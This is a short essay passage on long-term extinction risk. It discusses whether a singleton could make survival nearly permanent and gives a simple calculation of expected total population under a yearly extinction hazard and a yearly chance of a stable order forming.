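A reader's comment on *the lethal reality hypothesis* accepts that extinction is permanent but replies that a competent singleton, a single authority able to prevent challenges to itself, might be nearly permanent too. The same reader expects a civilisation that has developed every possible technology to face little continuing risk. Competition and new inventions make a lasting danger plausible. A singleton would end the competition, and developing every possible technology would end the new inventions. But a singleton with bad aims would be just as hard to remove, so long survival under it might not be desirable.

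Even a small yearly chance of forming a stable order that lowers extinction risk can account for most of the expected total population. If h is the yearly rate of extinction and s is the yearly rate at which such an order forms, the chance that the order comes first is s/(h + s). With an AI risk of 50% per century and s at 0.1% a year, this chance is about one in eight. If the order then cut extinction risk to 0.001% a year, a steady population would have an expected total of about 12,700 years' worth of people, compared with 145 if the AI danger never ended. If the order ended extinction risk permanently, the expected total would be infinite for any s above zero, unless energy or materials ran out.
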